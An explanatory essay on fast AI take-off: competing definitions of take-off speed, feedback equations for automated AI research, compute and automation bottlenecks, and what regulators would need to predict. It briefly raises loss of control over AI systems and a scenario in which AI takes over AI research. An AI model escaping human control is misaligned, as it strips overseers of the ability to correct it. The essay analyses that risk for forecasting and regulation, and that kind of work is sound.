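# Fast AI take-off: why it is hard to predict and what that means for regulation

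## What a fast take-off is and what regulators try to predict

An AI "take-off" is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as a human to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A fast take-off takes months or less. Nobody has seen one, and researchers disagree about whether one can happen. The route they discuss most is automating AI research, which is the research and development that produces better AI systems, including the coding and the experiments. If AI systems did that work, each could help build a better successor, and progress might speed up a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

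### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in three steps in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965):

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design machines better than any that people can design.
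3. Those better machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's wording only implies that the last step repeats. Ord (2026) describes the repetition explicitly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, with one AI system creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better than its predecessor at intellectual work, including AI research.

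Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. A machine that can improve its own design may find the next improvement smaller or harder than the last. Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole process in which AI systems help to build better ones, and deliberately includes cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Good's argument also doesn't specify a speed, since its three steps hold whether each generation takes a week or thirty years to build. Later authors therefore had to define speed separately, and did so in different ways.

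### Three ways to measure speed

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of a take-off by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, a slow take-off takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate take-off was likely but didn't rule out a slow one. Usage has loosened since then. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, describes the classic "fast takeoff" view as one in which vastly superhuman AI arrives within months, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

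Clock time is the natural measure for someone who wants to know how long people would have to react, but its start and end points are hard to define. Cotra calls the terms for both "very slippery", and finds it hard to say how superhuman a system is without naming what it could achieve in the real world. It is also unclear whether superintelligence means beating the unaided humans of some fixed year or beating people and institutions that by then have strong AI of their own.

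Some authors avoid this problem by choosing milestones that are easier to test. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts its take-off period at the "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine learning engineering, and ends it at AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, according to a figure the paper takes from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Because these measures start at different points, we can infer little about one duration from the other. With any such measure, the developer is best placed to observe progress because it has the systems and can test them. Outsiders need access to do the same, and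 nobody knows the full duration until the end point arrives.

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed judging take-off speed by the growth of the world economy instead. Take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year one. The research group AI Impacts quotes this test beside Bostrom's limits.

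"Slow" is misleading here. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in a little under 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Doubling in one year requires 100 per cent, which Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) puts at about 30 times the present rate. According to the same piece, a few years at that pace might bring all the technologies that would normally arrive over a century.

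AI Impacts searched history for periods that would fail the test, in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only candidates it found were before 3000 BC, and figures for world output that early are very rough.

Anyone can apply Christiano's test, because statistical offices publish the numbers. But it measures the effects of AI on the economy, and those can lag far behind the AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report that language models largely drafted under human direction, note that the two definitions give different results if capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. In that case, a take-off by Bostrom's definition might begin and end while output statistics showed nothing unusual.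 A catastrophe could also come before the growth, in which case the statistics would never show a take-off.

The most recent of the three definitions drops both end points, so nobody has to decide whether the systems involved are at human level or whether the result counts as superintelligence. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses advances which would otherwise take years into months or less. They compare the rate of progress with the "rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years". If progress ran at ten times today's pace, for example, a year's worth would take about five weeks.

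An intelligence explosion in this sense is the most plausible cause of a fast take-off, but the two are not identical. The acceleration could begin before AI reaches human level in everything, and it could stop short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues think AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or cyber operations long before it does so in general.

The people who could see such an acceleration are mostly employees of AI companies, because developers use new systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside the companies noticing. In a note, they concede that defining the term precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work. Part of the difficulty is that AI progress has no agreed unit. A new system may do old tasks with less computing power or do tasks that no earlier system could,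 and it is unclear how to add the two together.

### Why smooth progress can still be fast

A fast take-off does not require a sudden jump, because smooth growth can also be fast. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without any sudden jump.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes a related point about the economy by splitting it into an AI-driven part and everything else. To use invented figures, suppose that AI initially accounts for 1 unit of output out of 100 and its output quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year.

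| Year | AI-driven output | Other output | World output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | 4% |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

World output more than doubles between year 3 and year 4. It rises by less than 80 per cent in the four years ending with year 3, so the take-off is fast by Christiano's test because no four-year doubling comes first. Yet the AI-driven part of output grows at a constant rate throughout. In the first two years, an economist watching total output would see little more than a good boom.

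Those who expect a gradual take-off often argue that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. They are probably right about the order, though the stages could still be close together. Gradual progress helps regulators by letting them examine weaker systems before dangerous ones arrive. But if the whole sequence fits into a year, the weaker systems may arrive only a few weeks before the dangerous ones.

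### Speed is not the same as arrival date

None of these definitions specifies when human-level AI will arrive. A forecast that it will arrive in 2030 doesn't settle whether superintelligence will follow later that year or in 2060, and regulators would be in a very different position in each case.

Cotra suspects that much of today's disagreement about AI risk comes from this gap. Many people who are not especially worried do now expect human-level AI within a few years, but they expect it to change the physical world very slowly. To isolate the disagreement, Cotra supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028 and considers what people expect next. Believers in a fast take-off expect AI to speed up AI research in a feedback loop that produces vastly superhuman AI within months. They expect that AI to then develop centuries' worth of technology in months,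 weeks or even days. On the "slow" view, the feedback loop starts only once machines have also taken over the physical side of AI production, so the same transformation takes years. Sceptics, as Cotra reads them, expect no take-off, and think research will go modestly faster or merely keep up its old pace where it would otherwise have stagnated.

The two questions are separate, but their answers may well be linked, and authors disagree about the direction of the link. Cotra thinks that a slower take-off probably goes with a later arrival. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues instead that an early arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a common name for human-level AI) makes a slow take-off more likely, partly because today's handful of leading developers can coordinate more easily than a larger field could later.

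The definition of AGI also links its predicted arrival date to the length of the take-off. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind. A lower bar makes the arrival date earlier and the take-off longer by the same amount, even if everyone expects the same events. Anyone who compares two forecasts therefore has to check what each counts as the start of the take-off.

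### What a regulator has to predict

Regulation can apply before harm occurs (ex ante) or after it (ex post). Drug approval is ex ante, because a company must run trials and satisfy an agency that a new medicine works and is safe enough before selling it. Liability for careless driving is ex post. A driver who carelessly injures a pedestrian has to pay compensation, and a court decides how much by looking at what happened. The prospect of paying gives drivers a reason to take care, so ex post rules can also prevent harm, but the court doesn't have to predict the crash. Many activities fall under both kinds of rule. For example, a company may still be sued over an approved drug.

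The drug agency does have to forecast. If a medicine might damage the liver, the agency has to identify that risk, estimate how many patients would be affected, judge how bad the damage would be and weigh it against the medicine's benefit. It also has to estimate how soon the damage would appear, since that determines how long the trials must run. An ex ante regulator normally predicts an event, its probability, its harm and its date. The approval tests that some people propose for AI rely on the same predictions, as do compute thresholds, which place duties on developers of models whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power.

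All four are harder for a fast take-off. The drug agency can count cases among trial patients, but a take-off has no past cases to count. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters of human-level AI have no settled predictions yet, so nobody can check their record. The harm covers a very wide range. Chan and colleagues discuss capabilities that outrun society's ability to adapt, loss of control over AI systems, and the erosion of checks on power. They set these against medical cures and other benefits that might arrive years or decades early. The date matters because rules take time to write and bring into force.

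Regulators have to choose which event to predict before they can estimate its probability or date, and the choice can change the date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which requires the economy to put such machines to use, was 2116. A legislator who took the definition of "human-level AI" from one question and the date from the other would be wrong by 69 years even if both forecasts were accurate.

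Of the three definitions, Chan and colleagues' is the most useful to a regulator, mainly because an acceleration of AI research can in principle be measured while it is happening, and perhaps while the systems involved are still weak enough for people to control. The period in Bostrom's definition can't be measured until superintelligence exists, and Christiano's test can be applied only after a year of growth in an economy that AI has already transformed. Chan and colleagues' definition can also be turned into a numerical threshold. For example, a rule might take effect when three months bring as much progress on a fixed measure as a year did in some earlier period. Bostrom's definition is still the better guide to how long people would have to respond, and Christiano's is a useful public check on what companies report. Before a statute could use Chan and colleagues' definition, someone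 would have to choose the measure, set the earlier period for comparison, and require companies to hand over the data.

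## How AI could speed up its own development

AI systems can speed up AI progress by improving software (algorithms, code, training data and the way a company runs its research) or hardware (chips). Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because its feedback loop can be much faster. A company can use a better AI system for research almost as soon as it has one, but better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

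### The software loop

AI systems add to the labour that goes into AI research. That labour produces systems that are more capable or cheaper to run, which then add more labour. Older technologies have had similar loops without setting off explosive growth. Engineers use computers to design better computer chips, for example. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because of the share of the work it could take over. While people still do most of the research, a better AI system speeds up only a small part of it. At full automation, when AI can do every part without human labour, a better system speeds up all of it.

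Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this automated workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can generate. The unit is the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 5·10^5 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The calculation is then

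10^13 ÷ (5·10^5) = 2·10^7,

or about 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten either way in the tokens per working day, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that the company could deploy 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The weak point is the conversion of the tokens an AI system produces into a number of human workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, and if an AI token represents as much work as a token of human thought, OpenAI's daily output matches the work of 80 million people. Basing the conversion on the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length gives 2.4 million to 24 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a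 human brain, gives only about 100,000. Even that is ten times the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI developers employ, not all of whom are researchers.

Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as today's systems. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson acknowledged that the first such systems might need a thousand times more computation to match a human expert. That would reduce 20 million researchers to 20,000, still about twice the current staff.

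### When the loop accelerates

More labour doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Davidson's talk gives an example in which one AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the findings double the system's efficiency, so two copies can now run on the same chips. The second doubling is harder. If it takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows down. At six papers, the work needed has doubled along with the workforce, so the pace stays the same.

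Economists who study innovation often use an equation that captures the same contest, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time.
- E is effective research labour, which counts people and AI systems together in researcher-equivalents.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises it by only 41 per cent, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work.
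- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. A higher β means that they get harder faster.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, E^λ ÷ A^β. If labour stays constant, the growth rate falls as A rises, so a company with a fixed staff makes slower and slower progress.

Full automation changes this because labour now depends on software. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues write this as E = kA, where k is a constant. The growth rate becomes

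k^λ · A^(λ−β),

which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, says which way it goes:

- If r is below 1, ideas get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If r equals 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a constant rate.
- If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

In Davidson's example, λ is 1 because two copies write twice as many papers. In the four-paper version, β is about 0.42 and r is about 2.4, while in the eight-paper version, β is about 1.42 and r is about 0.7. Researchers infer r from history. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, the loop is probably strong enough to accelerate.

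The step E = kA is easiest to defend when every improvement makes AI cheaper to run. Many improvements make AI more capable instead, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume a proportional relationship and concede that this is "potentially questionable". Ord points out that a model built on efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't have to. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

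The symbol r does not mean the same thing in all of these papers. Ord uses it for the exponent on A in the final equation, 1+λ−β, rather than for the returns ratio λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

### An example with numbers

Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. (Ord's exponent and the returns ratio are both about 1.39 here, but only because β is close to 1.) Since λ−β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling after full automation takes about 4.5 months, the time software progress now takes to double the efficiency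 of training.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since full automation | Software quality, start = 1 | Pace of progress, start = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11 |

Progress becomes more than ten times as fast as at the start after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months. A year's worth of today's progress then takes about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes late. After more than ten months, progress is only a little over twice as fast as at the start, and a company could easily mistake that speedup for the result of a good year.

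The three definitions of take-off speed classify this path differently. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, it becomes an intelligence explosion towards the end, because the last five doublings take less than five months rather than the nearly two years they would take at today's pace.

Bostrom's definition requires two end points that the equation lacks. Full automation of AI research is not quite the same as human-level AI in everything, and nobody knows how many doublings separate it from superintelligence. If a 512-fold improvement were enough, the take-off would last about 17 months. Bostrom would call that moderate, and it is a little slow even for the looser usage in which "fast" means within months. If an eightfold improvement were enough, the same equation and parameters would give a take-off of less than eleven months.

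Christiano's test gives no verdict at all, because the equation leaves out the economy.

The figure of 17 months depends heavily on λ−β, and r alone doesn't fix that difference. In the theory behind the equation, as Ord sets it out, λ is at most 1, so 1.40 is unusually high. If both parameters were half as large, with λ at 0.70 and β at 0.505, r would still be 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. A regulator can therefore use an estimate of r to judge whether progress would speed up after full automation, but can't learn much from it about how soon.

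Taken literally, the equation also reaches infinite software quality about seven weeks after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues don't believe this, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. Ord adds that each turn of the loop takes time, which a continuous equation leaves out.

### How quick and how large

The example is cautious in one respect: it assumes the first doubling takes as long as a doubling takes today, even though full automation might have just added millions of researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes that initial jump. It starts from AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and simulates what follows while the company's compute stays constant.

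In a simple version of the model, the 900-fold increase in labour speeds up software progress by a factor of about 15. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate one another's work and need compute for their experiments. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes another factor of 5.5. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave lower figures on average, with a typical answer equivalent to a factor of 10. Forethought settled on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

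It uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns ratio, r, with a median of 1.2. It also sets a ceiling on software efficiency, between a million and 10^16 times the starting level, and r falls as software approaches that ceiling. The ceiling is the most uncertain input and involves a good deal of guesswork. The results below come from random draws from these ranges and from a range for how much parallel work helps.

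| AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into a year or less | Chance that it fits into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" in the table means progress from software and compute together. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to each, so three years of AI progress without new chips requires six years of software progress. About three years separated OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 from the first ChatGPT. In the simulation, a change of that size starts from systems that already match the experts in AI research.

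The initial jump in speed matters as much as the returns ratio, r. If software progress became eight times as fast on the first day and r were exactly 1, a year would bring four years' worth of AI progress with no further acceleration. Even with r below 1, a company could have a year of very rapid progress before the speed-up faded. A fast take-off therefore does not require a returns ratio above 1, although Chan and colleagues' example depends on one.

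Forethought rightly puts little faith in the exact percentages, which depend on ranges that its researchers chose, often by judgement, and on a scenario in which no one pauses to check that new systems are safe or legal. It concludes more broadly that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast unless someone discovers a radically different approach to AI. That is slower than the take-off over days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible. But Forethought also gives about a 20 per cent chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research.

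The results are conservative because they assume constant compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If growth like that continued during a software explosion, the additional chips would run more AI researchers and more experiments.

### Efficiency and capability

The number of researchers and their ability are interchangeable in the feedback equation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that if this were true, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

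Tadepalli therefore models two kinds of improvement separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Each has its own returns ratio, and progress keeps accelerating only if both ratios are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI systems finish their own tasks sooner, but the remaining tasks still have to be done by people. If capability is the only one improving quickly, the company has to spread a fixed amount of compute over more tasks, and its supply of AI labour stays the same.

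In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation. The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the outcome depends on how fast it shrinks. This helps anyone watching for an explosion, because they can try to measure the speed of automation now, before it is complete.

Tadepalli estimates the capability ratio at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The main evidence is the growth of AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes in half of its attempts. By Tadepalli's estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The efficiency ratio is much lower at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided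 by the growth of research staff (0.86).

Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80 per cent of draws, which makes it the likely obstacle. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent.

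An "explosion" in Tadepalli's sense could still be very slow. With a binding ratio of 1.07, progress accelerates only slightly. If the model's long-run formula applied from the start, efficiency would have to improve at least a quadrillion-fold before the pace of progress rose tenfold, and that may be more than is ever possible through software. A ratio barely above 1 can't produce a fast take-off without a large initial jump or gains in hardware.

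Prices give outsiders some indication of how quickly AI is becoming more efficient. Epoch AI reports that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. But part of that fall comes from better chips, and the public sees prices only for systems that are on sale. A developer that used its best system only for research could make large efficiency gains without changing any price, or its chip purchases and electricity use.

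### Better chips and more of them

AI already helps engineers design chips. Ord distinguishes two ways it could do more: producing better chip designs for existing factories, and developing new tools and processes for making faster chips. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the most explosive version in 1985. In it, AI systems do all the work of improving chips, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings, however many there are, fit within four years of the start.

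Real chips can't follow this path for long, because factories would have to produce and deliver each generation before it could help design the next. If that took at least six months (an invented figure), every doubling from the third onward would also take at least six months. Chip speeds could then improve at most fourfold a year, and the acceleration would end. Ord also notes that chipmakers have needed more and more researchers and money just to maintain the historical rate of improvement.

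Designing a better chip for existing factories is quicker than making many more chips, though the new design must still go through production before anyone can use it. To make many more chips, companies must build and equip factories and find the electricity to power the chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually shorten this process by speeding up robotics and automating chip production. Until robots can do most of the building, expanding production this way will probably take years.

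Hardware is also far easier for outsiders to observe. A design team's work may stay secret, but a regulator could track chip deliveries, construction permits, grid connections and orders for manufacturing equipment. This data would be hard to interpret, because AI companies are already expanding as fast as they can. A surge in orders might mean that AI had begun to speed up chip production, or only that investors were optimistic.

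### Several loops at once

Software and hardware feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would fade on its own. Suppose AI labour depends on both software efficiency and the power of the available chips, and improves both. In a simple two-loop version of the feedback equation, the returns ratios are added together. A software ratio of 0.8 and a hardware ratio of 0.3 are both below 1, but their sum is 1.1, so progress accelerates. A regulator therefore couldn't rule out an explosion just because the software ratio was below 1.

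*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to the whole economy. Research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, as when better chips help software researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. "Singularity" here is a mathematical term meaning that the modelled quantities become infinite, so the result is best read as a sign that growth accelerates sharply and that the model stops applying before the six years are up.

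Davidson and colleagues find that tasks that resist automation don't overturn this result if AI takes over the other tasks fast enough. Their abstract describes the simulation as simple, and the six-year figure deserves no more confidence than the percentages from Forethought. The timescale is still informative because a loop that runs through factories and investment takes years to build up, and parts of it would appear in company accounts and national statistics. But the software part could advance much faster than those figures would show.

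### A new method on existing chips

A single discovery could cause a large jump without any feedback loop. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A method that made each chip ten times as productive would have the same effect as adding about ten million more. Davidson notes that such a gain matters much more once AI can do all of a researcher's work. Today it would make a chatbot cheaper, but after full automation it would turn an AI workforce of 30 million into one of 300 million. A tenfold improvement takes about eleven months in Chan and colleagues' example, whereas a discovery like this would produce it in one step.

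How soon a new method takes effect depends on what it changes. A method that makes an existing system cheaper to run, or gives it better tools, could take effect as soon as the company had installed and tested it. A method that required training a new system from scratch would take effect only after a training run, and the largest runs can take three months or more. In both cases, the jump gets bigger as companies install more chips, because the same discovery then applies to more of them.

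History offers little help in forecasting this kind of jump. Forethought's simulation extrapolates smooth trends and leaves out radical changes of approach, so it may understate the chance of the most extreme outcomes. There would also be little to see beforehand, because the chips would already be running and the important event might be an experiment known to a few people in one company. If they published the method, other companies with large stocks of chips could make the same jump soon afterwards.

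### Copying one capable system

Once one AI system can do the work of developing AI, copying it requires no further discovery. Training the system takes so much computation that the same chips can then run an enormous number of copies. In a made-up example from Davidson, the chips could carry out 40 million forward passes a second, each of which is one run through the network and typically produces one token. At the time of Davidson's talk, only hundreds of people at AI companies worked on advancing the best systems.

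A company can load copies of an AI model onto its chips far faster than it could hire and train people. Epoch AI adds that if the copies learn from their work and share what they learn, they could pick up missing skills very quickly. It also expects the planned expansion of compute to support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

Copying doesn't make a system more intelligent, and it increases labour only once for a given stock of chips. But copying is the main reason to expect an initial jump like the one in Forethought's simulation. The jump would be smaller if AI learned the last few research tasks one at a time, because the company would already be using copies for the others. After the jump, further progress depends on the returns ratio and on how well millions of copies can divide up the work.

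The estimate of 20 million researchers assumes that OpenAI devotes all its computing power for running models to research, but most of that power presumably serves customers. A company that moved a large share of it to internal research might raise prices, tighten usage limits or delay new products. Customers would notice these changes but would struggle to identify the cause, because an ordinary chip shortage would look much the same, and demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. Only the company's own records of how it divides computing power between customers and research could show the reason.

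## What could slow or stop the speed-up

The feedback equation includes one factor that slows progress, which is that ideas get harder to find. In the example from Chan and colleagues, progress still becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. But the example assumes that AI researchers never have to wait for chips, people, training runs or data.

### Experiments need compute

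Researchers usually have to test a new AI idea by training or running a model. If millions of AI systems did research on today's chips, each could run very few experiments. They might cope by designing more informative experiments and discarding weak ideas after small tests. But most good ideas might need a large test, however clever the researcher.

Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to describe how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually achieves almost nothing without extra compute. The table gives labour and compute equal weight and holds compute fixed.

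| AI labour, start = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.00 |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds σ to the feedback equation. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when the returns ratio (r) is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, explosive growth requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

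They then estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies can substitute compute for researchers, they should have used far more compute per employee as a result. The four companies did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

In their alternative version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw computing power, and assume that a useful experiment has to grow with the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

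The same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data don't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they applied a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate based on it "could be badly wrong".

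The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89, just below the threshold. Even a σ of 0.89 would limit the speed-up only weakly, because with equal weights, research effort could still grow about 325-fold before it reached the ceiling. The height of the ceiling therefore matters more than its existence to a regulator concerned with the next year or two.

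The speed-up depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. More efficient algorithms don't remove this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs in the same proportion. Better extrapolation might remove it, because a company that could learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size could do a thousand times as many with the same chips. The company could also stop enlarging its frontier runs for a while and use its new chips for research.

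*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages of compute for running AI researchers and training new models, as well as for experiments. A company that runs more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips has less compute left to test their ideas.

### Tasks that resist automation

Economists use "weak-link" models to describe production in which one poor component holds back the whole. These are also called O-ring models, after the defective gasket involved in the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. According to *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025), economists have recently used them to argue that weak links can limit how much AI raises productivity.

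Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. AI takes over part of the work and does it faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. The table shows how many times as fast the whole project becomes.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times as fast as people | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
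| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI does 90 per cent of the work in a 100-day project, the human part still takes ten days, so the project can become at most ten times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would still be enough for an intelligence explosion. To keep the speed-up below threefold, people would have to retain about a third of the work.

Weak links also make the last steps of automation the most valuable. If AI works 100 times as fast as people, automating the final tenth of the work raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to 100 times. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same point about the whole economy, where automating the final tasks removes the remaining bottlenecks. A modest speed-up at 90 per cent automation is poor evidence that the speed-up from full automation would also be modest.

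How long people keep their share of the work matters as much as the size of that share, which is why progress can explode in Tadepalli's model without full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that an economy with complementary tasks becomes fully automated in the limit if, for every task, both data and the productivity that machines gain from it grow without bound. Neither condition is certain to hold, and even if both do, full automation could take a very long time.

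Poor judgement about which ideas to pursue could plausibly slow AI research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models' judgement on proposals for AI safety research. An AI system wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred, so guessing would get about half right. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, got 60 per cent, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Almost all the models were statistically close to chance, including some of the best at general agent tasks.

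The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions, so people find this kind of judgement hard too. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Most importantly, the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether a proposal would work, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

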